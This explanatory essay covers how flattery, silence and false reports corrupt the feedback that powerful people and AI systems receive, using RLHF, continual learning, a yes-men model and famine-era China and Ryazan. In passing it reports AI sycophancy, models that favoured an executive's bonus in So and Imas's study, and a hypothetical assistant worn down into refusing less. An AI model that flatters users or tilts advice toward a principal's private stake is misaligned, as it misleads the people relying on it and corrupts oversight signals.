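# Flattery and degraded feedback around powerful people and AI systems

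## What the powerful learn from others, and how AI systems learn from people

People who depend on someone powerful tend to soften what they tell that person, so the powerful often know less about their own affairs than they think. For example, a sales director who decides the pay and promotions of a dozen branch managers might ring them in March to ask how the new pricing plan is going. Sales have fallen since the plan began. The manager in Leeds praises the plan. The manager in Hull has doubts, but when the director mentions that bad weather has kept customers at home, he agrees that the weather must be the cause. The manager in York talks about staffing and doesn't mention that two large customers left over the new prices. The manager in Bradford has entered April's orders in the March accounts, so sales there seem to have held up.

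The director will use these answers to decide whether to keep the plan. The answers are the director's feedback signal, meaning any information a person or system uses to judge how well it is doing and to change what it does. The branch managers are dependents, because their pay, safety, work or comfort rests on the person they report to. Someone who relies on an AI system and also rates it is a dependent too. In everyday speech, all four managers flattered the director, but they damaged the signal in different ways, and a remedy for one kind of damage may not fix the others.

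The manager in Leeds offered praise, which social psychologists class as ingratiation. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) describes ingratiation as behaviour that makes a person more attractive to someone else or curries favour with them. Praise can be sincere and even true, but the manager's praise contained very little that the director could act on.

The manager in Hull engaged in opinion conformity, which means agreeing with a superior's opinion. Park and colleagues count it as an indirect form of flattery, because agreeing with people endorses their judgement. Unlike a compliment, it also makes the director seem to have two sources for the weather theory when there is really only one. A subordinate who habitually agrees, and reports what the superior already believes or wants to hear, is a yes-man. People direct both praise and agreement at those who control something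 they want, and Park and colleagues argue that the expected benefit grows with the status gap between them.

The manager in York kept silent about bad news. Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, and it seems to be common at work. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a boss. They most often kept silent about the performance or competence of a colleague or boss (37.5 per cent of the sample), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35 per cent). The sample is small, and the volunteers knew that the study was about speaking up, so the proportion who had kept silent is a poor guide to workers in general. It also does not show how much a boss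 misses, because it includes anyone who had kept silent even once.

People may also stay silent to spare the listener's feelings. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam mark and that the friend then asked about it. On a seven-point scale, their reluctance to tell averaged 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted this reluctance far better than fear of blame did. The conversations were imaginary and between equals, so the study doesn't show how people behave with a boss. Still, the results suggest that a promise not to punish people for bringing bad news would remove only part of the silence.

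A director on the telephone cannot tell a branch without problems from one whose manager hides them. Praise can make silence about problems more convincing. In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken imagine a chief executive who is wearing no clothes. The employees do not mention it, and a few compliment the outfit. The executive takes comfort in the compliments and dismisses the handful of people who stare.

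The false figures from the manager in Bradford do a further kind of harm. A director who distrusts compliments can ignore them and read the accounts. If the accounts are wrong too, the director needs an independent check, meaning evidence that neither the powerful party nor its dependents can shape. Bank records of what customers paid might work, provided the branch managers have no influence over them.

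### How a language model learns from people

Developers build a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, in stages, and only some of these use people's judgements. In the longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a body of text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) puts the size of that text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. Training adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. People take part only as the writers of the text, and nobody has yet judged the model's answers. Given a question, a pretrained model tends to continue the text as though completing a document.

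Developers next train the model on examples of good answers. After that comes the stage at which opinions count directly, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give the responses people rate highly. In the version that Lambert sets out, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, for instance two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and picks the better one. A large collection of such choices trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The scores have to predict the raters' choices by this rule:

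P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point should win about 73 per cent of the time, and one that leads by two points about 88 per cent. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to raise the average score. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from the starting model.

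The rule for training the reward model uses only which answer raters chose, not why they chose it. Suppose raters compare two equally accurate answers and 73 per cent of the time pick the one that begins by complimenting the question. The reward model will learn to add about one point for the compliment, just as it might for a clearer explanation, and the last step will then train the language model to give more compliments.

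Collecting more ratings would not fix this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from a statistical perspective, treats ratings as noisy evidence of an underlying preference. Random errors, such as careless clicks, roughly cancel out in a large sample, but a bias that most raters share remains, and more ratings only measure it more precisely.

But human ratings are only one source of the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others. In mathematics and coding, developers can often reward answers that pass a program's check, such as a comparison with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, they can write a list of explicit criteria, called a rubric, and have another language model grade the answer against it. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and preference comparisons are now the two dominant forms of supervision where nobody can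 check the answer mechanically. Lambert notes that much of the "human" feedback in RLHF today comes from AI models.

Companies mix these sources. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to OpenAI's published rules and whether users like the answers among the signals OpenAI considers. The company explains that the relative weight of each signal shapes the resulting model. Flattering feedback from users would therefore be only one part of the mixture, and its effect would depend on how heavily the developer weights that part and whether the other parts can contradict it, as a known solution to a mathematics problem can but a rater who shares the users' bias cannot.

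### What changes after release

Most AI models stop learning when they are released. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The model's weights, or parameters, then stay fixed as people use it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the news publication Transformer, points out that telling such a model it did well does not change its weights. If every model stayed frozen, flattery from users could not train it.

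But developers also collect feedback from users, train a new version of the model partly on it, then test and release that version. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the year after its launch, each with new training of the kind described above. Companies can draw on data from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer, among other sources. A compliment in a chat can therefore affect the weights of a successor version weeks or months later. Before releasing that version, developers have time to discard bad data or hold back a bad version.

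Continual learning, which here means repeatedly updating a model's parameters from its use after deployment, shortens or removes that interval. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates it with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. After six months, users have a different model from the one that evaluators tested. In one scenario, CodeBot refuses certain requests and some users push back, saying they are security professionals. If the update rule favours satisfied users, the model would learn that pushback usually comes from legitimate people, and over thousands of conversations it would refuse less and less. In this thought experiment, which has no measurements behind it, the feedback changes the model in a way its developers did not choose, even though most of these users are honest and nobody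 sets out to corrupt it.

The Oxford piece, from January 2026, said continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most advanced models. Later that year, the newsletter Gradient Flow, in *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, counted more than 20 start-ups built around some form of learning from use. It still regarded routine changes to the weights as the harder step, partly because a system that keeps changing can absorb bad feedback. At least one widely used coding assistant already retrains every few hours on its users' reactions. Part of the difficulty is deciding which reactions should lead to lasting changes in the model. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), which proposes a way to train models on logged conversations, notes that a user's reply may not be a reliable basis for such a change.

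A system can also use earlier feedback without any change to its weights. A model works from its context, the text available to it at a given moment, and a correction in that text can improve the next answer. The improvement is lost once the correction drops out of the context. Memory features address this by storing notes outside the model and putting them back into the context when they seem relevant. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests this difference by training a model on 20 facts, one after another, and then questioning it without showing the facts again, so that any benefit must come from the weights. For comparison, the original model gets the fact in its prompt.

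AI systems can also learn from feedback without any change to their weights. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an AI agent with fixed weights an external memory and had it serve simulated bank customers, with four attempts at each of 97 tasks. After each attempt, the agent received feedback and wrote itself a short rule for next time. It succeeded 1.6 times as often as the same model without memory when the feedback was only a verdict of right or wrong, and 2.6 times as often when the feedback on failed attempts also included the correct sequence of actions. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, but a program graded nearly all the tasks by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one, which leaves little room for generous marking.

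The same program also supplied the feedback without error, so no simulated customer said that all was well when it was not. Tablan and colleagues note that outside the laboratory, feedback may come from a customer who confirms that the problem is solved or an employee who signs off on the work. Those people may give false assurance out of politeness, haste or fear. Because the agents share a memory store, a lesson drawn from one person's false assurance could reach every other agent that reads from it. A system with such a memory learns from people in the sense that matters here, even though its weights do not change.

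### The AI as flatterer and the AI as recipient

Most public discussion of AI and flattery concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise its user at the expense of accuracy. In that case, the user holds the powerful position and the model is the subordinate. The roles can also be reversed, with the AI in the powerful position and the people below it responding with praise, agreement, silence or false data.

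Flattery and misleading feedback can occur in the same conversation. If a model tells a user that a weak business plan is strong, and the pleased user presses thumbs-up, the model has flattered the user. The user has sent the model's developers a misleading rating, but did so honestly and without trying to please the model. Sycophancy is therefore useful evidence about the feedback that produced it, but it does not show how people who depend on an AI system would rate it. The user in this example loses nothing by pressing thumbs-down, while a clinic that can no longer run its appointments without the system, or a contractor whose next job the system assigns, might.

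The subject here is feedback to the AI, because developers rely on it to find and correct other faults, including sycophancy. If people stop reporting a fault, or start rewarding it, further training on their reports will not remove it. The question is whether the feedback to a system that learns from people gets worse as more people depend on it, and if so, how.

A signal gets worse, in the sense used here, when it departs further and in a consistent direction from what an independent check would show. Ratings that only became noisier would be a smaller problem. When more people depend on a system, two changes usually happen together, and they may have opposite effects on the signal. The system gets feedback from more people in more circumstances, and some of them will notice errors that others miss. But each user may also have more to lose by complaining, or be less able to tell when the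 system is wrong. Similarly, the sales director with a dozen branches would learn more from a hundred if the extra managers were free to talk.

Feedback can also get worse without changing the learner much, so the effect on the learner needs a separate explanation. Flattery could give the learner false beliefs about the world (the false-information route), reward the behaviour that people praised (the reinforcement route), or raise the learner's view of its own ability or worth so that it heeds correction less (the self-image route).

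## Why an honest subordinate shades a report

When the manager in Hull agreed that the weather must explain the fall in sales, he may have been afraid of the director or keen to please, but he could also have agreed without either motive. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that a pay scheme can reward agreement with the boss even if the worker isn't afraid and the boss doesn't enjoy flattery. The problem arises from the firm's ordinary need to get people to work hard on questions whose answers it cannot check.

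In the model, a boss has to estimate some quantity, such as the best price for a product. A worker can investigate, and more effort produces more accurate evidence. The boss cannot observe the effort, so cannot pay for it directly. The boss also has an estimate, but it is rougher than the worker's. *Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the paper, explains that if these two estimates are all anyone will ever learn about the quantity, the boss can only reward the worker for coming close to the boss's own figure.

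At first this works. The boss's and the worker's estimates both scatter around the truth, so a careful worker's estimate will usually be closer to the boss's than a careless worker's. The boss may want accuracy, and is using their own opinion as a rough answer key. But if the worker gets a hint of that opinion, perhaps from a remark in a meeting, the worker can earn more by moving the report towards it.

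### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Prendergast's paper. A worker estimates from their own evidence that the best price is £100. This estimate has a variance (average squared error) of 4, so it is typically wrong by about £2. The boss's estimate equals the true best price plus an error with a variance of 16, typically about £4. The worker has not seen the boss's estimate but hears a remark suggesting that it is £120. The remark may be inaccurate, with an error variance of 5 around the boss's estimate. All these errors are independent, and nobody knows anything else about the price.

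The boss knows something about the price, so the remark tells the worker a little about the truth. As evidence of the truth it has a variance of 16 + 5 = 21, against 4 for the worker's own evidence. The best estimate gives more weight to the figure with the smaller variance:

(21 × 100 + 4 × 120) / 25 = 103.2

To earn the most, however, the worker has to predict the boss's estimate. The worker's evidence is a poor guide to that, because it differs from the boss's figure by both their errors, with a variance of 4 + 16 = 20. The remark has a variance of only 5:

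(5 × 100 + 20 × 120) / 25 = 116

The worker therefore believes that the best price is about £103, but if pay falls with the squared gap between the report and the boss's estimate, the worker does best to report £116. The squared gap averages 4 for that report and about 168 for a report of £103.20.

Some of the movement towards the boss is learning rather than distortion. Kim and Ryu point out in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that a person may conform to an instruction because it contains information. The move from £100 to £103.20 is learning of this kind, and the other £12.80 comes from the pay scheme.

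Suppose the boss's estimate is in fact £118. The report of £116 then looks like confirmation from someone who has studied the question more closely. A boss who treated it as independent evidence with a variance of 4 would settle on £116.40. If the boss had seen the worker's actual evidence, the combined estimate would have been £103.60.

A boss who knows how the worker calculates can try to undo the shading. The report is one fifth the worker's evidence and four fifths the remark, so the boss can subtract four fifths of the estimate of £118 and multiply the remainder by five. This also multiplies the error in the remark by four, so the boss recovers the worker's evidence with a variance of 84 instead of 4.

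The hint also weakens the incentive to work. Without the hint, a worker who let the variance of the evidence rise from 4 to 9 would increase the average squared gap from 20 to 25 and lose pay. With it, the gap grows only from 4 to about 4.2. The firm introduced the bonus to encourage investigation, but the worker can now collect nearly all of it by listening to the boss.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive contracts so that workers have reason to be honest. A worker on a flat salary gains nothing by reporting £116, but also has less reason to investigate. Suppose the salaried worker does less research and honestly reports evidence with a variance of 9. Combining that report with the boss's own estimate gives a variance of 5.76. Under the bonus scheme the worker's evidence is better, but even the shrewd boss ends up with a variance of 13.44, not much lower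 than the 16 the boss had before asking anyone. Prendergast also concludes that the desire to conform leads to more centralised decisions, perhaps partly because a boss who learns so little from subordinates has less reason to leave decisions to them.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute that firms have to choose between effort and honesty. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, they showed that an optimally designed contract, or "integrity contract", can secure both. Such a contract has to depend on more than the gap between two estimates, since any bonus for closing that gap favours £116 over £103 once the worker has heard the remark. So the distortion comes from a particular, though common, kind of contract. Whenever a boss awards bonuses or promotions by personal judgement, agreeing with the boss is liable to count as good work.

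### What reduces the shading

Later evidence of the truth does the most to keep a report honest. If the best price will come to light before the firm pays the bonus, the firm can reward closeness to that price, and the worker earns the most by reporting the honest £103.20. Even a chance of this helps. With the same squared penalty, a worker who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the truth will come out, and otherwise expects to be judged against the boss's opinion, should report £109.60. At a 90 per cent chance, the report falls to about £104.50.

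De Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013), in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, analyse a firm in this better position. One of their examples is a drug company whose clinical trials will show whether its beliefs about a safe and effective design were close enough to the truth. The worker benefits only if the project goes ahead, so has no reason to echo the manager. The manager may still want to withhold her view, because a worker who hears it may do less research. But she should share it if doing so saves the worker enough wasted effort.

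Outside evidence can also come from customers. In *Why organizations fail*, a survey of models and cases, Garicano and Rayo (2015) describe Siebel Systems, which sold software for managing customer relationships. In such businesses, engineers tend to exaggerate the cost of customising the product and salespeople tend to exaggerate its value. Siebel based both groups' pay and promotion largely on customer satisfaction, which neither group could improve by agreeing with a manager.

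If no such evidence is available, the boss can at least hide the opinion. If the remark in the example were much vaguer, with an error variance of 80, the worker's best-paid report would drop to £104, only £3.20 above the honest estimate. Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their views plain. One explanation in the post is that these bosses have their own bosses, who also judge by agreement, so a manager whose staff disagree with him looks incompetent. If so, adding another layer of management would not help. Prendergast and Topel, in *Favoritism in Organizations*, similarly warn that monitoring supervisors' decisions can itself create yes-men.

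*Yes-Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins, 2007) models a related pattern among employees who compete for a promotion and make investment decisions using private information they gather. The employees become yes-men when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little further information arrives. A supervisor who is already nearly certain will tend to blame a contrary decision on bad judgement, and without later results nobody can show that the decision was sound.

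Their remedies include having a committee evaluate employees, which reduces the influence of any one supervisor's opinion, and holding contests among people who do similar tasks. They also suggest a larger pay rise for the winner. In a model where employees decide how much to find out, a larger prize presumably makes them better informed, even though it sounds like an invitation to flatter. A firm could also replace the contest with individual contracts.

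Some subordinates are tempted to disagree too much. Kim and Ryu argue that when only the subordinate knows how good the evidence is, defying the boss can be a way to look talented. A boss who rewards dissent for its own sake may therefore get reports distorted toward disagreement.

### Whether markets remove yes-men

Walter Block's *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Quarterly Journal of Austrian Economics, 2001) argues that the real problem lies in government. Block says firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, whereas government bodies get no such automatic feedback, or only a very weak form of it. In effect, he proposes that profit and loss provide the later evidence missing from Prendergast's model.

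Some well-known failures fit this argument. According to McEntire's *Dysmemic Pressure* (2024), middle managers at the phone maker Nokia knew for years before its smartphone business collapsed that its operating system, Symbian, was failing, but they sent optimistic reports anyway. NASA engineers knew that seals in the space shuttle's boosters eroded in cold weather but signed off on the fatal Challenger launch, and the agency carried on. McEntire also describes employees at the bank Wells Fargo who opened fraudulent accounts to meet their quotas. Wells Fargo survived, as did BP and JPMorgan, two companies that Garicano and Rayo discuss. BP workers told an inquiry that some safety incidents went unreported because people feared blame or retaliation. At JPMorgan, a trader and his direct boss hid losses for months.

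Garicano and Rayo warn that they chose failures as their cases and use them as parables, so the cases cannot show how often markets punish distorted reporting. The employees' motives also differed somewhat from the one in Prendergast's model, since several were hiding losses or avoiding blame. Still, the cases show that a large company can operate with badly distorted reports for a long time.

Slow feedback may be part of the reason. McEntire argues that distortion lasts longer where its consequences are distant or hard to trace, as in strategic planning, than where events quickly prove people wrong, as on trading desks. JPMorgan's losses arose in trading, however. The trader and his boss recorded their positions at the most favourable prices available within each day, so the people whom the fast feedback should have exposed were able to distort it. Investors may also fail as a check. In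 *Groupthink*, Bénabou models how denial of bad news can spread through markets as well as organisations, and finds that it is contagious when one person's denial harms the others.

Another difficulty with Block's reply is that competition removes only firms that do worse than their rivals, so if every firm struggles to judge its employees' work, the survivors will have yes-men too. The firms in Prendergast's model already choose the most profitable arrangement open to them, yet some inefficiency remains. Market losses also fall on the whole company, often after the worker has collected the bonus, and rarely show which report was shaded. Block is probably right that many government bodies have even less to correct them, since a state that collects false harvest figures does not lose customers to a competitor. But a market is only one possible source of later evidence and is often slow to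 provide it.

### Agreement that seeks liking

While the worker in Prendergast's model wants to look accurate, a subordinate who ingratiates wants the boss to like them, and may agree about matters unrelated to the job. Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, studied this with a formal model and a laboratory experiment. In their model, a manager gives some weight to rewarding the best performer and some to rewarding the worker whose opinions are closest to the manager's. Workers weigh the chance of a higher payment against the discomfort, and sometimes the expense, of giving up their own opinion.

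In the experiment, three workers performed a task and a manager decided how to divide unequal payments among them. Everyone had stated opinions on four topics about artistic taste and public policy. In one version, workers could change their stated opinions after learning the manager's. In another, they could do the same, but the payments were random, so conforming could not earn them money.

Most workers moved towards the manager's opinion. Robin and colleagues compared the two versions and found that most of this movement was strategic, although some people conformed without prospect of reward. Workers who had performed worse conformed more. Most managers favoured the best performers, but a significant proportion also rewarded agreement. Managers gave opinions less weight when they knew that workers could have changed them to please.

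These managers could see how well each worker had performed, and some still paid for agreement. When the experimenters tied managers' own earnings to the workers' output, managers gave more weight to performance but still rewarded similar opinions, and workers conformed as much as before. Charging workers to change their opinions did discourage them from doing so. Better evidence of performance therefore reduces this kind of agreement less than the kind Prendergast describes, where the boss rewards agreement only because he has nothing better to judge by. Subordinates can also favour a superior without a bonus of their own. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) found that several AI models told to report to a chief executive recommended deeper investment cuts when that executive's bonus was at stake.

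The distortion in Prendergast's model depends on whether the firm has an independent check. Asking more people does not replace that check, just as collecting more ratings does not remove a bias that the raters share. Suppose that the best price really is £100 and that a hundred workers, who have all heard the same remark about £120, investigate it separately, each with evidence as good as in the example. If the firm pays them for matching the boss, their reports will average about £116, and nearly all will fall within a pound or so of one another. If the firm instead tries out different prices in randomly chosen shops and pays the workers according to the results, the reports that earn them the most will average about £103.

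## Rulers who received false reports: grain in China and meat in Ryazan

In 1958 Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise farm and factory output rapidly. In the same months he forced senior colleagues who had advised caution to confess their mistakes. Local officials therefore had a clear signal of what Mao wanted to hear, and their careers and safety depended on him. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, according to estimates collected in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). False harvest reports contributed to the famine, though scholars disagree about how much.

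### How the harvest grew on its way to Beijing

The exaggeration began in the villages. On 8 June 1958, officials of a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes per hectare. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) report in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* that by late September the wheat record had reached about 64 tonnes, and officials in Guangdong had claimed about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare. The real average for all grain that year was under 2 tonnes. Mao encouraged provinces, counties and townships to compete, and the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, printed the results. He and Wu (2025), in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, found 1,888 such claims in the newspaper, from 865 counties.

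Government statisticians might have corrected the totals, but the national statistics bureau had no local offices and relied on bureaus that answered to local leaders. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised his provincial counterparts to report whatever pleased those leaders and to keep the genuine figures in case the central government asked for them later. The provinces then sent totals like these to Beijing (in millions of tonnes, from Fan and colleagues):

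| Province | Reported harvest, 1958 | Later corrected harvest | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 308% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100% |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13% |

The central leaders knew that officials exaggerated. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for this when he told Mao that the national harvest would be 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst. The corrected figure is 200 million, so even Tan's worst case was 88 per cent too high. According to He and Wu, the national total for 1958 was overstated by the same percentage, and the total for 1959 by 59 per cent. The boss in Prendergast's model can discount a shaded report because he knows how the worker arrived at it, but Tan had to guess how much to discount. The exaggeration ranged from 13 per cent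 in one province to 308 per cent in another.

The state was the only lawful buyer of grain, and it used these figures to decide how much to take. Until 1957 it had fixed each area's quota for three years on the basis of past yields. In 1958 it switched to the estimated harvest for the coming year. Officials had to collect 80 to 90 per cent of any surplus, according to He and Wu. At a rate of 85 per cent, a hypothetical district that harvested 100 tonnes and needed 70 for food and seed would owe 25.5 tonnes if it reported honestly. If its officials overstated the harvest by 88 per cent, it would owe about 100 tonnes, its entire crop.

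The state did not take that much nationally, but in the 1959–60 season it collected a record 39.7 per cent of the crop, then resold part of it to the countryside. In a review of Zhou Xun's *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a collection of archival documents, the political scientist Thomas Bernstein (2013) describes how officials used torture when they could not find the grain they had reported. In Shizhu County, Sichuan, county leaders had their subordinates tortured to make them find hidden stocks, and the subordinates went home and tortured villagers.

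The suspicion of hoarding had some basis. Meng and colleagues note that before the Leap, local leaders often under-reported harvests so that they could keep more grain. A central official who heard of a poor harvest could not easily tell whether the report was honest. Officials therefore had two reasons not to send bad news. They might be punished for it, and their superiors might not believe it.

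The false surplus also led to decisions that made the real shortage worse. Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with so much grain, and he proposed planting less. In 1959 the area sown fell by about 10 per cent and the harvest fell by 15 per cent. China exported 4.16 million tonnes of grain that year, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s.

### What Mao knew

Fan and colleagues argue that the central government was largely unaware of the famine until the end of 1960. To test this, they compared two decisions about grain across the provinces from 1954 to 1966. The central government decided how much grain each province had to send out, while during the Leap provincial officials decided how much to sell back to their own villages. The central government began systematically taking less from the worst-hit provinces only in 1961. Provincial officials were selling more grain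 back to hungry areas by 1959, so they evidently knew about the famine.

This test cannot distinguish a government that did not know from one that knew and did nothing. The documents show that some bad news got through. In April 1958 the party's central office circulated a summary of telephone reports of acute food shortages and starvation in 16 provinces and regions. That October, Mao expressed concern that 40,000 people in Yunnan had starved to death. According to Bernstein's earlier article, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), Mao also recognised in late 1958 that officials were sacrificing peasants' welfare to production because they feared being called "rightists", meaning opponents of party policy.

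In March 1959 Mao told a party conference that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Some scholars think this shows he was ready to accept mass death. Bernstein thinks it was hyperbole, because soon afterwards Mao worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation.

At a party meeting in Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap and the false yields. Mao purged him and began a harsher campaign against rightists. A few local officials still reported shortages that year. The central government told them to find solutions themselves, and some months later the officials reported that the problem was under control, although it had grown worse. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, hunger and violence had killed about 1.05 million people by the time Mao received a report about it in October 1960. He then ordered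 investigations across the country.

Bernstein concludes that Mao wilfully ignored what he had learned in 1958. Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, goes further and argues that many reports from the countryside kept Mao well informed. But the cut in planting is hard to explain if Mao knew how scarce grain was. Even a ruler who cared nothing for peasants would want more land under grain in a shortage, since he needed grain to feed the cities and to export in exchange for machinery. When he made that decision in 1958, Mao probably believed the harvest was large, but also knew that people were starving in some places. He was at least partly responsible for his own ignorance in 1960, because after Lushan he punished the kind of person who might have corrected him.

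### How much of the famine came from false reports

No study isolates the share of deaths due to false reports. Meng and colleagues come closest to measuring a related cause, a collection system that could not adjust to a bad harvest. They estimate that in 1959 the state left rural people with an average of 2,329 calories a day, and they calculate that people needed 804 to stay alive. The countryside as a whole had enough food, so the deaths must have come from uneven distribution.

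They explain the unevenness with an example of two farming regions that each need 100 tonnes to live on. In a normal year, region A harvests 250 tonnes and region B harvests 170. The government allows for an occasional bad year and fixes its collection at 106 tonnes from A and 29 from B. If both harvests then fall by a fifth, A keeps only 94 tonnes and B keeps 107, so people go hungry in the region that grew more. Meng and colleagues found the same pattern across 19 provinces. Famine death rates were higher where the land was more productive, and they rose with the gap between the expected and actual harvest. They attribute 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths to this mechanism.

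In their account, the information problem is mainly delay. Verifying a harvest often took more than a year, so in practice the targets were based on harvests at least two years old. Past exaggeration could raise the targets further, but their explanation doesn't depend on it. A fixed quota helps a government that distrusts its officials, because they gain nothing by lying about this year's crop, but it also means that true reports of a failed harvest make no difference. Fan and colleagues object that the system had been flexible enough to take less grain from flooded provinces in 1954 and 1956, and blame false information for its failure to respond in 1959. Meng and colleagues reply in effect that even the 1954 relief was out of proportion to the losses.

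Ambition may also have mattered. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. They reported that alternates took about 3 per cent more excess grain and that political rank explained 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate. These figures are no longer safe to use, because the editors of the American Political Science Review warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared leaders ranked just above and just below the line between the two groups and found a difference in grain collection three times as large as the average difference. Even if that result is right, it shows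 how eager officials were to take grain, not whether they lied about how much there was.

He and Wu instead studied the effect of fear. They compared how about 1,400 counties with different numbers of victims of the Anti-rightist Campaign changed during the Leap. That campaign began in 1957 and purged many officials who had criticised party policy. An increase from 55 victims to 226 raised by 11 percentage points the chance that the state left a county with less than a subsistence ration, and raised death rates by about 8 per cent. Two earlier campaigns of repression unrelated to grain policy had no such effect. Counties with more victims were also more likely to announce record yields, but that effect is small and statistically weaker. Fear seems to have caused deaths through the seizure of grain at least as much as through false figures.

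Fan and colleagues estimate 4.08 million excess deaths in 1959, 10.12 million in 1960 and 2.12 million in 1961, when the government sent help. State granaries still held 16.5 million tonnes of grain in 1960. Accurate reports in late 1959 could have saved millions of people, but only if Mao had been willing to act on them. His treatment of Peng a few months earlier makes that doubtful.

### Meat in Ryazan

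The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made his wishes just as public. In May 1957 he promised the country plenty of meat, milk and butter, and he soon set a goal of overtaking the United States. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Ryazan, a farming region south-east of Moscow, offered to help. Early in 1959 he promised that the region would triple its meat deliveries to the state within the year, from about 50,000 tonnes to 150,000. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) describes how the region became the centre of a national campaign.

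By the usual account, Ryazan met the target by using up its future supply. Farms slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock as well as the animals raised for meat. Officials took cattle from peasant households, and farms bought animals in neighbouring regions with money meant for machinery and buildings. In December Larionov announced success, received the title Hero of Socialist Labour and promised 180,000 tonnes for 1960. But the region had few animals left and delivered about 30,000 tonnes. Peasants who had lost their cattle had little reason to work for the collective farms, and the grain harvest fell too. Larionov killed himself in the autumn of 1960, as the scandal was breaking.

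Anyone who weighed the Chinese crop could have shown that the reported yields were impossible, but weighing the Ryazan meat would have confirmed the report, because much of the meat was real. The Ryazan figure was misleading because of what it seemed to mean, like the March sales figure in Bradford after the sales manager included April's orders. An inspector in Ryazan would have had to count the living cattle or find out where the meat had come from.

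Paperwork was also a poor safeguard, because a false delivery usually needs a buyer willing to sign for it. Harrison, who studied accounting fraud in the Soviet economy, found that cases commonly involved conspiracy and that political and social connections often secured lenient treatment. Kometchikov, in *The Tula's «Ryazan affair»*, describes how the leaders of neighbouring Tula also pursued "big meat" in the same two years.

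### Why fear leaves a ruler ignorant

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the general problem the dictator's dilemma, in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the more reason they have to hide their discontent, so the less the ruler can learn from their support. Suppose half of all officials think a policy is failing. If nobody fears punishment, about half will praise it. If critics lose their jobs or lives, nearly all officials will praise it, and they will do so whether 5 per cent or 95 per cent of them privately object. Repression makes open opposition rarer but leaves the ruler less sure who the opponents are. Wintrobe argues that rulers respond partly by buying loyalty with generous pay and privileges. That may make a revolt less likely, but it also gives the recipients more to lose if they bring bad news.

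Rulers can also lose information through their choice of advisers. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a ruler who needs an adviser to judge threats, while a plotter may offer that adviser a reward for changing sides. A competent adviser can tell which plots will probably succeed, so he can betray the ruler when he is likely to gain from it. A less competent adviser cannot judge a plot's chances, and because the penalties for failure are severe, he is more likely to stay loyal. A secure ruler faces few serious plots and can risk appointing the better adviser. An insecure ruler may prefer a mediocre one, despite getting worse advice on everything else. Liu adds that dictators do sometimes appoint able people to deal with complex problems, but typically purge them once the problem is solved.

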